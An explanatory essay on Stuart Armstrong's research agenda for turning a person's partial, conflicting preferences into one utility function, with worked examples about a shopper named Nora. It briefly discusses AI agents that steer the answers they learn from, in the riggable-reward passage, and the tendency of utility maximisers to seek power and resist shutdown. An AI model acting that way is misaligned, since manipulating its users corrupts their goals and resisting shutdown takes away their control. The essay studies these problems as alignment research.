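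Even with a perfect scan of Alice's brain, an observer who finds a variable in it still has to know that it stands for her chance of winning. Philosophers call the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong's *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* turns it into a question about particular cases. An internal variable stands for something outside to the extent that the variable can be used to predict that thing. The philosopher John Searle denied that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. Armstrong's explanation is that its internal variables don't track temperature well enough. For example, a cup of tea placed beneath a thermostat can raise its reading without warming the room.

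By this test, Nora's idea of an outdoor hen can be well grounded even though she is wrong about her own eggs, if it fits most of the hens she comes across. Armstrong warns that someone who searches a brain long enough could build a complicated variable that matches almost anything by accident. Observers therefore need limits on which variables they may use.

### Asking without changing the answer

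At any moment, people are thinking about very few of the things they care about. Armstrong compares the rest to a translator's knowledge, which comes to mind when the translator sees a sentence. He reaches these preferences with one-step hypotheticals, short questions or events that lead a person to form a mental model and make a judgment in it. The hypothetical can come from a friend's question, an email or a television in the background, and the person doesn't have to answer aloud.

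The questions can be strange, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe. But a question must not need a long description, since the description could sway the answer. It also has to be the first of its kind that the person meets within a short period, such as a week. Asking Nora a thousand questions therefore means imagining a thousand separate versions of the same week, each with one question, so that no answer can affect another. Nobody could run this test, so the AI has to estimate what she would have said.

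If the period were an hour, the AI would give too much weight to passing urges, such as Nora's hunger before lunch. Over a year, her values could drift or somebody could manipulate them. A week is a compromise, and *One-step hypothetical preferences* offers it only as an example.

A short question can start a long train of thought. Armstrong imagines being asked, during the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, whether ten firefighters should try to save a relic if there is a 10% chance that all of them will die. He might answer at once that no object is worth a life. Or he might reason that the relic is a valuable medieval artifact, that millions of people would appreciate it, that the risk amounts to one expected death, and that firefighters accept such risks, before deciding against the attempt. Armstrong counts the separate comparisons as preferences but not the conclusion, because it depends on what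 he happened to consider. This excludes long arguments, but if someone asked Armstrong for his view, he would give the conclusion, and a synthesis of the comparisons might not reproduce it.

The weight of a preference is harder to obtain than its direction, and *One-step hypothetical preferences* calls weights difficult to define. *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) tries the method on an imaginary robot, which gives somewhat different weights when the wording changes, so each preference is assigned an average weight and a measure of spread. A commenter on that post objects that when some things matter thousands of times more than others, people are bad at using a consistent scale and don't notice the inconsistency. An AI that relied on their answers alone would reproduce the error. Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, however certain the person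 feels, because they are so unfamiliar.

When a preference depends on a false belief, the AI corrects for that belief. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would bring him happiness and respect, the AI keeps those two preferences but steers him away from the relationship if it would bring neither. Nora's agent would treat her mistake about the eggs the same way.

An AI that asks people what they prefer and then acts on their answers has a reason to steer those answers. Asking "You don't mind which eggs I get, do you?" might make Nora easier to satisfy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, using the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The child can expect a reward of 10 if the goal is to become a banker and 1 if it is to become a doctor.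 If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother. They call a learning process that allows this riggable.

Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Asking the mother and asking the father now give the same 50% chance of each career, so the process is unriggable. That isn't enough, though, because an agent may still be able to give itself an easier goal. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent will want that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal it will receive without changing the side it plays. The chance of wanting white to win stays at 50%, but the agent will now want to lose, which is much easier.

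The safest kind of process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the goal depends only on facts the agent can discover but not change. The child is in this position if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals what they both think. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable using counterfactuals, which are facts about what would have happened. One-step hypotheticals fit this idea well. Nora's agent can't change what she would have said last week to a question that nobody asked, so it gains nothing by flattering or misleading her now.

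### When the wording decides the answer

Nora's answers still depend on the wording after the motive to steer her is removed. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone how much they would pay for a small violin, at different times and in different words. The prices vary widely around an average of about 5.5, but they also differ systematically between morning, midday and evening, and change when the question truthfully describes the violin as handmade.

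An AI could average the prices equally, or give extra weight to the evening prices because there are fewer of them. It could also consider whether the morning or the evening self represents the person better, and whether the liking for handmade things is a real preference or a passing feeling. Armstrong would use the person's meta-preferences to help make these choices. In practice, the AI could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed, so it would have to learn how the person prices things in general, then adjust a single answer about the violin for the time of day and how the violin was described.

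Prices can at least be averaged, but the test is harder when the wording reverses the answer. Suppose Nora would say yes to a snack bar "made with cricket protein" and no to one "made of ground-up crickets", each with a weight of 3. If half the questions use each wording, the average is zero and she appears not to care. If three-quarters say "protein", she appears to want the bar with a weight of 1.5, and if three-quarters say "ground-up", she appears to dislike it just as much. Both descriptions of the bar are true, and there is no natural list of all possible short questions that would fix the proportions, so whoever chooses the list determines the preference the test assigns to Nora.

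When a reader asked Armstrong whether his hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them, he answered that they do a bit of both. He expects answers to novel questions to contradict one another more than answers to ordinary ones, but in a pattern that he thinks an AI can learn from. The pattern might show that Nora reacts with disgust to any food described as "ground-up", including beef. The AI could then set that reaction aside if she would want it to. If the pattern showed only that she has two opposite reactions, more data of the same kind would not resolve the conflict.

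People who answer at random may later invent reasons for their answer and stick to it. Armstrong's method can avoid this because nobody actually asks Nora the hypothetical questions. The method is also less vulnerable to accidents than long reflection is, since an accident of wording changes only one answer among thousands, while an accident early in reflection can affect everything that follows.

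A commenter on the violin example questioned the whole approach, because Armstrong describes answers given after the first question or two as tainted, while people usually suppose that thinking about something for longer makes their opinion more valid. Armstrong could reply that the later answer also contains more of the questioner's influence. That reply is good when the questioner is a powerful AI with an interest in the result, but weaker when Nora spends a quiet evening deciding what she thinks about crickets. In that case, a rule that prefers her first reaction needs a better justification.

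### From familiar cases to strange ones

Even if Nora answered endless questions, her answers would cover only situations that she can picture from a short description. A utility function has to rank every outcome, including those that only a very capable AI could bring about. To extend preferences, Armstrong mainly uses a concept's web of connotations, the other ideas that go along with it in ordinary experience. People who want "natural" products usually assume that these are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. Naturalness is no longer well defined in a world of advanced biotechnology, but an AI could still ask whether a product is healthy or pollutes. Which of these matters depends on the reason for the original preference. Someone who opposes genetic modification might accept the same crop produced by selective breeding, or might object to any such tampering.

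*Full toy model for preference learning* gives a simpler case, in which a robot sorts objects from a conveyor belt into bins and recognizes only two kinds, red cubes called rubes and blue eggs called bleggs. Then a purple cube arrives. The robot could ignore it as neither kind. It could treat the cube as a partial rube, with a reward that depends on how closely it resembles one. Or it could put the cube in whichever bin fits best, including two spare bins for intermediate objects. All three rules give the same result for every object the robot has encountered before. The choice between them depends on how the learning software happens to generalize, on a default the designers set, or on any meta-preference the robot has.

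A purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty flat faces, is even harder to classify. Its color is halfway between red and blue, and it is nearly round like an egg but has sharp edges like a cube. This robot associates rubes more strongly with sharp edges than with overall shape, perhaps because it has sensitive fingers, so it classes the icosahedron with the rubes. A robot with different fingers might have called it a blegg, even though both robots would have had the same preferences about every ordinary rube and blegg.

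People can also be mistaken about how they would feel in an unfamiliar situation. *Models of preferences in distant situations* (2019) describes a rich person who says they would save rather than spend if they were poor, but who would actually spend. An AI that follows the person's present judgment may hold them, once poor, to a view they formed before they had ever been poor. If the AI instead follows their future judgment, it relies on a preference that they don't have and may never have. That preference could also depend on whether illness, alcoholism or a bad investment made them poor, and an AI might be able to choose the cause. Armstrong hopes for a synthesis that reaches an acceptable outcome either way.

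Armstrong would rather avoid situations where the things people associate with a strong preference no longer occur together. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019) uses the examples of a species created to enjoy slavery and of livestock bred to want to be eaten, like the talking animal in Douglas Adams's fiction. Once willing slaves exist, freeing them against their wishes has little point. But people who do not want slavery, and have never had to separate it from suffering and coercion, have reason not to create such beings at all. Armstrong therefore gives these situations an automatic penalty that other preferences can outweigh. He applies it only to moral ambiguity, so a future with spaceships and today's morality gets no penalty.

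One commenter thinks an AI should guess low when it is unsure how good a situation is, because an AI that looks for the best outcome will seek out whichever situation it has overrated most. Overrating a situation can therefore cause a disaster, while underrating one only means a missed opportunity. This is a strong argument for caution, as long as a tolerable and less ambiguous alternative is available.

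Another commenter reverses the case by asking whether we would be right to change a happy society that had never had the concept of liberty. If not, it is unclear why our own starting point should have special status. Armstrong answers that he is trying to represent actual people's values, and that different people would get a different synthesis. This is consistent, but it doesn't fully account for the penalty. As Armstrong acknowledges, the person whose preferences the AI is serving may not share the wish to avoid ambiguity, in which case the caution comes from the designer.

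### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's later work treats the extension of preferences as one example of a wider problem. He uses "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind a goal stop fitting the world, and "concept extrapolation" for carrying the goal over to new concepts. In a 2022 AXRP interview, he called it the very center of AI alignment, arguing that a more capable AI will model the world differently, and that goals defined in the old model will go badly wrong unless they change too.

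Armstrong gives the example of an AI that gets a reward for pictures labeled "happy". In its training pictures, every smiling person has the word "happy" written on the image and every unsmiling person has "sad". Once the AI learns to edit the text, it can write "happy" over an unsmiling face. It can't tell from its training whether the goal was the smile or the word. His team published a test based on such pictures, in which an AI has to notice that the two features no longer match and produce a candidate goal for each.

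In experiments with handwritten digits, the training images showed either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features in these images, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any single curve of the zeros would sort the images just as well, so there are hundreds of possible features. The AI can learn from new unlabeled images, such as a zero above a one, which features can vary separately, and this gives it candidates for what the labels were about. It still needs a person or a default to choose among them.

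By the time of the interview, Armstrong was doing this work at a company, Aligned AI, and planned to move from images to agents. His mathematical version of the theory was so general that he could easily construct examples in which extrapolation succeeded and others in which it failed, and he had come to see the problem as more experimental than theoretical. He also said that human values have no true essence to find, so no theory guarantees success or failure. The agenda's problem of extending preferences had become its own research program, which in 2022 had results on image classification but none on human values.

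### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai objected to this part of the agenda soon after it appeared. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should already be able to turn partial preferences into full ones, with the usual problems. Dai said that he valued "positive conscious experiences" but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. He argued that people approach such questions by doing philosophy, so an AI would need to understand what they are doing and do it too.

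Armstrong replied that the problem belongs to symbol grounding, the task of working out what a concept refers to, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it. This moves the difficulty to an earlier stage without removing it. His approach to grounding relies on ordinary experience, in which consciousness goes along with having a brain, reacting to injury and talking about one's feelings. Dai is asking about systems that have only some of these features, and ordinary experience doesn't settle whether they are conscious. The AI could treat every such system as ambiguous and avoid creating any, but it would still have to decide how to treat the ones that already exist.

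If the AI has to do philosophy, the approach seems to involve extrapolation after all. *One-step hypothetical preferences* describes its questions about novel problems as "a minimum extrapolation, the very first tentative step of CEV". But on the way to an endpoint, each round of reflection starts from the values that the last one produced. Armstrong asks many questions, but always of a person with the same starting values, and he never asks a follow-up once that person has answered, so the self-approving values he fears have no chance to develop.

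However, this limits only the number of steps. The rule that extends Nora's preferences from hens to unfamiliar minds may take them as far from anything she has considered as centuries of argument would, and she takes no part in applying it. In the interview, Armstrong's favorite example of a successful extrapolation was the move from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. People got there by arguing with one another for more than a century. A method that generalizes from the web of connotations of the word "men" in 1776 could easily have excluded women. His proposal avoids extrapolating the person but must still extrapolate the person's concepts, and a choice between two ways of doing so can matter as much as a choice between two courses of reflection.

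### Nora and the crickets

The cricket flour in Nora's recipe raises a small version of this problem. Her dislike of animal suffering comes from experience with dogs, hens and pigs, and its connotations include cries, blood, fear and attempts to escape. A cricket tries to escape but doesn't cry out in pain or look frightened, so, like the purple cube, it shares only some features of the familiar cases.

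The agent could decide that Nora's concern doesn't extend to insects and buy the cricket flour. It could count each cricket as a small fraction of a hen, but then the verdict depends almost entirely on the fraction. If a bag of flour takes 1,000 crickets and each counts for a hundredth of a hen, buying the bag is as bad as killing ten hens. If each counts for a ten-thousandth, it is as bad as killing a tenth of one. Or the agent could treat insects as a separate category and estimate how Nora would answer short questions about them, but her answers would depend on whether the questions mentioned protein or a thousand deaths.

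Under Armstrong's rule of caution, the agent should clearly leave the cricket flour on the shelf, which is sensible because Nora loses little by using wheat flour and can always decide about crickets later. But farmers also kill insects to grow wheat. If insect deaths count, nearly everything Nora eats is morally ambiguous, and the agent cannot avoid the question by choosing a different flour.

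## Combining conflicting preferences into one utility function

Once Nora's agent has estimated thousands of her partial preferences, it has to act on all of them together, so Armstrong's agenda combines them into a single utility function. He knows that people don't have utility functions, but he wants to build one mainly for stability. An agent that can modify itself has little reason to replace its utility function, because a replacement would usually lead to worse results as judged by the current one. An agent with circular preferences, like the stamp collector who paid 30 cents to get her own stamp back, does have a reason to change them. Armstrong expects human preferences to settle into a fixed form fairly soon, so he would rather deliberately build a stable synthesis than start with an unstable one and let it drift until it settles.

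He also wants a utility function because designers can move it from one AI or situation to another more easily than they can move other kinds of goals. The function can depend on the person's own state and on history as well as on the present world, so it can include wishes such as being an honorable friend or not speaking ill of the dead.

### Doubts about utility functions

One commenter on the agenda agreed that alignment needs some formal way of combining preferences, but doubted that the result should be a utility function. Suppose designers want a robot that lets people correct it, and they have a test that scores ways of making decisions by how well they allow correction. A utility function scores outcomes instead, so the designers must translate their test into a score for outcomes, and the robot must then work back from that score to a way of making decisions. Either step can introduce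 errors. The commenter still suspected that stability might require a utility function.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that a utility function cannot represent gaps in a person's preferences. It gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they tie. But some values may have no common scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security and no political freedom. They may prefer neither option, and the two may not be tied. If they were tied, a small pay rise in the second country would make moving the better option, but this person might remain as undecided as before.

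Such gaps don't make an agent exploitable as long as it remembers its earlier options. Suppose Nora prefers a fresh loaf to a stale one and can't compare either with a bunch of flowers. She might swap the fresh loaf for the flowers and then the flowers for the stale loaf, which would leave her worse off by her own standards. She can avoid this by refusing any offer that is worse than something she has already passed up. This defeats the standard argument that rational agents can't have such gaps and must therefore have utility functions. Armstrong makes the weaker claim that utility functions seem much more stable than the alternatives.

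*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives two further reasons for allowing gaps. An AI that fills them in might steer people toward a career or a form of society before they have decided which they prefer. Agents that maximize utility functions also often have reason to gain power and resist being shut down. But the paper acknowledges that a bare list of comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. One advantage of utility functions is that they are compact.

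Armstrong's agenda also prompted *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, which criticizes the idea that utility must be a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the world. If Nora cares about beauty, such a function has to identify beauty in an arrangement of particles. It also can't represent some simple preferences. Suppose pressing a button on any day is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that checks the world's history day by day for a press will never finish if nobody presses the button, so it will never return −10. The paper proposes assigning values directly to events, such as having fish for dinner, so that nobody has to evaluate a whole universe. It requires only that these values stay consistent with one another as probabilities change.

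A reviewer of that post agreed that the problem with physical descriptions is real, but thought the alternative only hinted at a solution and doubted that anyone needs preferences like the one about the button. For Armstrong, the criticism mostly concerns what should be assigned utilities. His partial preferences already compare situations that people can think about, so he could accept much of the criticism and still need a way to combine conflicting comparisons.

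### Normalizing, weighting and adding

Armstrong first groups similar preferences and extends each group to all situations, so that a fear of being mugged becomes an aversion to violence and theft in general. He then normalizes the preferences (puts them on a common numerical scale), multiplies each by its weight, and adds them up. He expects the sum to produce compromises, because people's preferences are rarely completely opposed. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent games online.

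The choice of scale can determine the result. Suppose Nora's agent is choosing among 101 dinners, one of which is a cheese whose taste she loves and whose smell she can't bear. She ranks the cheese above the other 100 dinners on taste and below them on smell, and the others tie on both. If the agent scores each preference from 0 to 1 and adds the scores, the cheese gets 1 + 0 and every other dinner gets 0 + 1, so all 101 tie.

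*Toy model piece #2* considers a different scale, on which each preference has a maximum of 1 and an average of 0. The liking gives the cheese 1 and every other dinner −0.01, while the dislike gives the cheese −100 and every other dinner 1. The cheese totals −99 and the other dinners 0.99, so Nora never gets the cheese. The post defends this kind of result on the ground that the dislike rules out only one option when it prevails, whereas the liking would rule out all but one. That is a sensible reason to let strong aversions win, but on this scale adding dishes to the menu makes the aversion stronger even though Nora's feelings haven't changed. With only 11 dinners, the dislike would give the cheese −10 instead of −100.

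Even with an agreed scale, addition fails in simpler cases. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, A to C, B to D and B to E, all with a weight of 1. Each comparison adds ½ to the winner's score and subtracts ½ from the loser's. The totals are 1 for A, 1 for B, −1 for C, and −½ each for D and E. A and B tie, even though the person prefers A to B, because B also gains points from beating D and E, which the person never compared with A. If the person also prefers B to another outcome F, B's score rises to 1½, higher than A's.

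Addition also counts the same information twice. If the only preferences are A>B and B>C, A's utility ends up 1 above C's. Including A>C, which already follows from the other two, raises the difference to 2.

### Energy minimization

Armstrong's replacement treats each comparison as a statement about distance. If a person prefers H to G with weight *w*, then *U*(H) should exceed *U*(G) by *w*. When the comparisons conflict, no function can get every distance right, so the AI looks for the one with the smallest total error. When every preference compares just two outcomes, the total, which Armstrong calls energy, is

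*E*(*U*) = Σ *wᵢ* (*wᵢ* − [*U*(H*ᵢ*) − *U*(G*ᵢ*)])².

The combined utility function is the one that fits the comparisons with the least total error, much as springs of different lengths and strengths tied together settle where the total strain is lowest. Each preference contributes the average error over its comparisons, so a preference doesn't count for more just because it ranks more outcomes.

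The weight appears twice, once as the desired distance and once as the importance of achieving it. Armstrong uses it for both because people who only slightly prefer one thing usually don't much mind getting the other. He accepts that the two could differ in other kinds of agents, and they can probably differ in people too. A parent may see almost no difference between two slices of cake and still insist that the birthday child get the larger one.

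In the example with five comparisons, only differences matter, so we can set *U*(B) = 0. D and E each appear in one comparison, and −1 satisfies both exactly. Writing *a* for *U*(A) and *c* for *U*(C), the remaining energy is

(1 − *a*)² + (1 + *c*)² + (1 − *a* + *c*)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2*a* − *c* = 2 and *a* − 2*c* = 2, so *a* = 2/3 and *c* = −2/3. The full result is A = 2/3, B = 0, C = −2/3 and D = E = −1.

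A is now above B, and a new preference for B over F would put F at −1 without moving anything else. The distance from A to C is 4/3, a compromise between the 2 implied by the chain through B and the 1 that the person stated directly. However, C is now above D, although the person never compared them and preferred B to each by the same weight. C is higher only because the comparison with A raised it, so its ranking above D is a by-product of the calculation.

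### A circle of desserts

The formula also gives an answer for circular preferences. As an illustration, suppose Nora prefers apple pie (A) to brownies (B) with a weight of 2, brownies to cheesecake (C) with a weight of 1, and cheesecake to apple pie with a weight of 1. Let *x* = *U*(A) − *U*(B) and *y* = *U*(B) − *U*(C). The energy is

2(2 − *x*)² + (1 − *y*)² + (1 + *x* + *y*)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 3*x* + *y* = 3 and *x* + 2*y* = 0, so *x* = 1.2 and *y* = −0.6. With brownies at 0, apple pie scores 1.2 and cheesecake 0.6.

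This ranking reverses two of Nora's three preferences, since she prefers brownies to cheesecake and cheesecake to pie. Ranking pie first, brownies second and cheesecake last would reverse only her preference for cheesecake over pie. The formula doesn't produce that ranking because it squares the errors, so one large error counts more than several moderate ones. Satisfying the other two preferences exactly would put pie 3 above cheesecake when Nora wants it 1 below, and that error of 4 adds a penalty of 16. The solution has errors of 0.8, 1.6 and 1.6, with a total penalty of 6.4. Any function that does not rank cheesecake above brownies has a penalty of at least 7.

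Under both rankings, the agent serves pie when all three desserts are available. If the pie has run out, an agent using energy minimization serves cheesecake, even though Nora prefers brownies and the circle no longer matters. Designers could instead minimize the total weight of the preferences they reverse. Here, the orders pie, brownies, cheesecake and cheesecake, pie, brownies would tie, since each reverses a weight of 1. This method would also produce only an order, and an agent that has to compare gambles needs to know how much better one option is than another.

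### Outcomes that nothing connects

Armstrong calls two outcomes linked if a chain of comparisons connects them. Minimizing the energy fixes the differences in utility within a linked group but not between groups, so by default he gives every group the same average utility. If the only comparisons are A>C and B>D, each with a weight of 1, then A and B get ½, C and D get −½, and an outcome E that appears in no comparison gets 0.

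A reader of an earlier version of the method noticed a danger in this. Someone might prefer more social connection when everybody has enough food and shelter, and might separately prefer a country with a good safety net if they were extremely poor. The two preferences aren't linked, so the comfortable worlds and the poor worlds get the same average utility. The best poor worlds can then rank above the worst comfortable ones.

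The robot in *Full toy model for preference learning* has the same problem with its blue eggs, the bleggs. It dislikes a blegg moving farther along the conveyor belt and leaving the room, but it has no preference between a blegg on the belt and one on the floor. The values of the positions on the belt must therefore average zero, so some are positive. The robot then counts certain bleggs on the belt as a benefit, though by common sense they should only ever count as a loss.

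A single question often solves this. Suppose Nora prefers soup to toast at home and jelly to gruel in the hospital, each with a weight of 1. The default gives jelly in the hospital the same utility as soup at home. If the agent also learns that she prefers toast at home to jelly in the hospital with a weight of 3, it can assign gruel 0, jelly 1, toast 4 and soup 5, which matches all three weights. But the agent has to notice that a comparison between home and hospital is missing, and Nora may not have an answer when the outcomes are unfamiliar.

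### The smooth minimum

Adding preferences together allows a large gain in one to make up for the complete loss of another. This may be wrong for identity preferences, which concern the kind of person someone is. Armstrong distinguishes wanting to understand black holes oneself, which is an identity preference, from wanting some human to understand them, which is a preference about the world. He suspects that identity preferences are more fragile, and suggests combining the identity preferences with a smooth minimum, a function that depends mostly on whichever preference is doing worst.

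In *Full toy model for preference learning*, a robot shares its room with another robot that sorts the same objects. Before they start, the first robot cares equally about its own sorting and the other's. During the work, it wants to have achieved at least as much as the other robot, so it prioritizes its own score while it is behind and doesn't mind which of them does the next job once it has caught up. A function close to a minimum can represent this pattern, but a fixed weighted sum can't.

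One common smooth minimum of two scores *a* and *b* is −ln(*e*⁻ᵃ + *e*⁻ᵇ). Suppose Nora wants to be a good cook and a good friend, and one plan for her year scores 11 for cooking and 0 for friendship, while another scores 5 for each. The first plan has the higher sum, 11 to 10. The smooth minimum is about 0 for the first plan and 4.3 for the second, so the agent would choose the second. The smooth minimum also rises somewhat when only the higher score improves. If one of the second plan's scores rose to 6, its smooth minimum would rise to about 4.7, whereas its ordinary minimum would stay at 5.

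Unlike ranking plans by their sums, ranking them by a smooth minimum depends on where each scale starts. Adding 10 to every friendship score changes neither the differences between levels of friendship nor the order of the sums. But the smooth minimum becomes about 9.7 for the first plan and 5 for the second, which reverses the choice. Energy minimization determines only differences, so designers who want to use a smooth minimum have to decide what counts as zero friendship.

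### Adequate outcomes

Armstrong accepts that the synthesis involves many choices like this one. He hopes that most reasonable ways of making them lead to an adequate outcome, meaning one that is no disaster by the person's present values and respects each strong value, even if it isn't the best possible. His example gives a weight of *q* to people getting what they choose and 1 − *q* to their pleasure:

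*U*(*q*) = *qU*ₚ + (1 − *q*)*U*ₕ.

An AI that maximized this utility function across the whole future would create very different worlds at *q* = 5% and *q* = 95%, but Armstrong considers both acceptable. When *q* is close to 0, people may be happy even though their choices don't matter. When it is close to 1, they may keep choosing things that make them miserable, as can happen in depression. He thinks few people would risk the universe's survival to change *q* within the middle range.

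A commenter asked why 5% is far enough from 0. Suppose all that matters is that people get what they choose, and that lowering *q* from 100% to 5% halves how much of that they get. Choosing 5% would then be as bad as a 50% risk of losing everything. Armstrong replied that no value of *q* is the true one, because people's preferences don't determine it. He added that people mind losing one of their values more than they welcome gains in another, so every value should get some share of the future, though he admitted his argument was still vague. His reply works if a person has no view about *q*, but if Nora has one, ignoring it leaves her worse off even in the middle of the range.

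A moderate weight also doesn't guarantee a moderate outcome. Let *m* be the share of Nora's dinners that contain meat. If her enjoyment is *m*, her satisfaction about animals is 1 − *m*, and *q* is the weight on enjoyment, the agent maximizes *qm* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*). It serves meat every night at *q* = 0.51 and never at *q* = 0.49, so it completely sacrifices one of her strong values even when the weights are almost equal.

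The argument does much better if each value has diminishing returns. With scores of √*m* and √(1 − *m*), the best share is

*m* = *q*² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²).

A weight of 0.4 then gives Nora about two meat dinners a week and a weight of 0.6 gives her about five, and she could probably live with either. But a weight of 0.05, still in Armstrong's acceptable range, gives her meat about once a year. An ordinary minimum of the two scores would give her meat half the time. Armstrong told the commenter that a smooth minimum might work better than a weighted sum, and this example supports him. The method of combination and the shape of each value affect whether an outcome is adequate at least as much as the weights do.

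Another reason Armstrong expects adequate outcomes is that the synthesis includes very general preferences, such as a strong preference against killing everyone, which push the result away from disasters that narrower preferences might produce in combination. He also thinks a rough approximation could be safe. Suppose an AI considers ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. People can easily see that this conflicts with their preferences, so a very capable AI trying to approximate the synthesis should see it too. In reply to a question, Armstrong accepted that this argument concerns only the approximation. The AI's intelligence helps it carry out the synthesis, but if the definition leaves out something people care about, a more accurate approximation will leave it out too.

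### Leaving the ranking incomplete

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Their rule ranks *x* above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, so it leaves options unranked where choices conflict. They prove that the ranking never goes in a circle, provided that we know what the person would choose from every finite menu.

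One of their examples is a set of circular preferences like Nora's. Suppose she picks apple pie when all three desserts are available. Pie then ranks above brownies, and brownies above cheesecake, but neither pie nor cheesecake ranks above the other because she has chosen each when the other was available.

| Desserts available | Nora's choice | Energy minimization | Bernheim and Rangel |
|---|---|---|---|
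| Pie, brownies | Pie | Pie | Pie |
| Brownies, cheesecake | Brownies | Cheesecake | Brownies |
| Pie, cheesecake | Cheesecake | Pie | Either |
| All three | Pie | Pie | Pie |

The rule never overrides Nora's choices, and Bernheim and Rangel show that no other rule with this property can rank more options. But the agent needs to know her choice from the full menu. If it knew only her choices from the three pairs, each dessert would rank below another and none would be best.

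The method also handles wording well. Bernheim and Rangel set aside features of a choice that affect what people do but shouldn't affect the evaluation, such as a default option or how the alternatives are presented. If Nora accepts a snack bar "made with cricket protein" and refuses the same bar "made of ground-up crickets", the method doesn't rank the bar against going without it. The proportion of questions that use each wording no longer matters, as it did when the agent averaged her answers. But one careless choice in a thousand is enough to erase a ranking, while it would hardly affect a weighted synthesis.

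A rule that never overrides people's choices can't correct their mistaken ones. Nora keeps choosing the mislabeled eggs, and the agent can improve on that choice only if its designers exclude choices she made on false information. Bernheim and Rangel allow exclusions, for example when a situation confuses or manipulates the chooser, but want people to state and justify each one. These exclusions depend on an assumption about what counts as a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann found that this kind of assumption is unavoidable.

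An agent with an incomplete ranking must still act when the ranking gives no answer. It can often ask Nora, but she may be unreachable, or the decision may be too complicated for her to follow. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) studies a similar problem for societies whose members have incomplete preferences. A single utility function can't represent such preferences, but a set of functions often can, with *x* at least as good as *y* only if every function in the set agrees. Danan proves that under some standard conditions a society's ranking can't be both complete and fully coherent about gambles. One solution is to rely on unanimous agreement where it exists and otherwise judge each option by the function least favorable to it.

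Nora's agent could use this two-stage rule. Suppose it scores dinners for her pleasure and for animal welfare, giving chicken 10 and 2, lentils 3 and 10, egg curry 7 and 7, and burnt egg curry 4 and 7. The first stage, unanimity, ranks the good curry above the burnt one but can't rank chicken against lentils. The second stage compares each dish's lower score, which is 2 for chicken, 3 for lentils and 7 for the good curry, so the agent serves the good curry.

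This is a sensible dinner, but the second stage brings back two earlier problems. If there were no curry, the agent would rather toss a coin between chicken and lentils than serve either, because the gamble averages 6.5 for pleasure and 6 for animals. The choice also depends on normalization. Dividing every pleasure score by ten doesn't change either ranking, but it gives chicken the highest minimum score, 1 compared with 0.7 for the curry. An incomplete ranking does limit the effect of the arbitrary scale to cases where Nora's values disagree. An agent that can usually ask her has good reason to leave the ranking incomplete, but one that must make large decisions without her still needs something like Armstrong's synthesis to complete it.

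### Coherent aggregated volition

Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, proposed a different way to build one consistent goal system, as an alternative to CEV. Goertzel considers goals and beliefs together, because what a goal means often depends on what the person believes. Given a population of people or AIs, the method searches for a set of goals and beliefs that does well by four criteria:

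- logical consistency
- compactness, meaning a short description
- average similarity to the goals and beliefs of the population
- evidence for the beliefs it contains.

Volition here means roughly what people actually choose. Goertzel changes Yudkowsky's story about Fred, who wants to kill Steve, so that Fred wants to marry Susie. An AI finds that Fred's reasons are rationalizations, predicts that a wiser Fred would reject the marriage, and concludes that he doesn't really want it. Goertzel would be extremely wary of any being that imposed such a conclusion on him, and thinks that part of being Fred is finding this out for himself. Goertzel's method would favor true beliefs, but not so strongly that facts always overrode people's attitudes, because it is hard to predict how someone would react to losing a belief they had built their life around.

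Goertzel also reports experiments that bear on Armstrong's approach. He gave a system for reasoning about probabilities some inconsistent beliefs and repaired them one at a time, each time substituting a belief that fitted the others better. The system sometimes ended up very far from where it began, even though a consistent set existed close to the start. The experiments didn't involve human values, but they suggest that a person could lose a value through a series of small repairs when a better solution was nearby. Goertzel's method and energy minimization both avoid this by searching for the best overall fit to the original material.

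The four criteria leave designers to choose how to average, how to measure simplicity and evidence, and how to trade the criteria off against one another. Goertzel considers this freedom an advantage and expects different groups to argue for different choices. He suspects that CEV would require just as many choices if anyone specified it as precisely. In 2012 he restated the idea as *Coherent Blended Volition*, because readers had taken aggregation to mean averaging. He wanted a conceptual blend of people's values and perspectives, which sounds more attractive than an average but is harder to turn into a formula.

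The method is for populations, but an agent could apply it to Nora by treating her attitudes at different moments as the population. The main danger would then be the compactness criterion. Her liking for meat and her concern for animals take longer to describe together than either does alone, so the criterion favors dropping one. Armstrong was trying to avoid this kind of sacrifice when he chose adequacy over elegance. Goertzel's criteria also reward consistency whether or not the person wants it. Nora does want it, but only mildly, and a formula that gives consistency a fixed weight doesn't reflect that.

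## Letting people's preferences about their own preferences count

Energy minimization gives Nora's agent a consistent ranking whether or not she cares about consistency. She cares a little, so an agent that serves her preferences should give her wish for consistency some effect. It is hard to say how much, because acting on a wish about her other preferences could change none of them or all of them.

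### The smoker and the regress

Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* gives the example of a smoker with a meta-preference against smoking. An AI that considered only his strong and steady desire for cigarettes would keep him supplied. This would misrepresent him, because his disapproval of the habit is as much a fact about him as his craving is.

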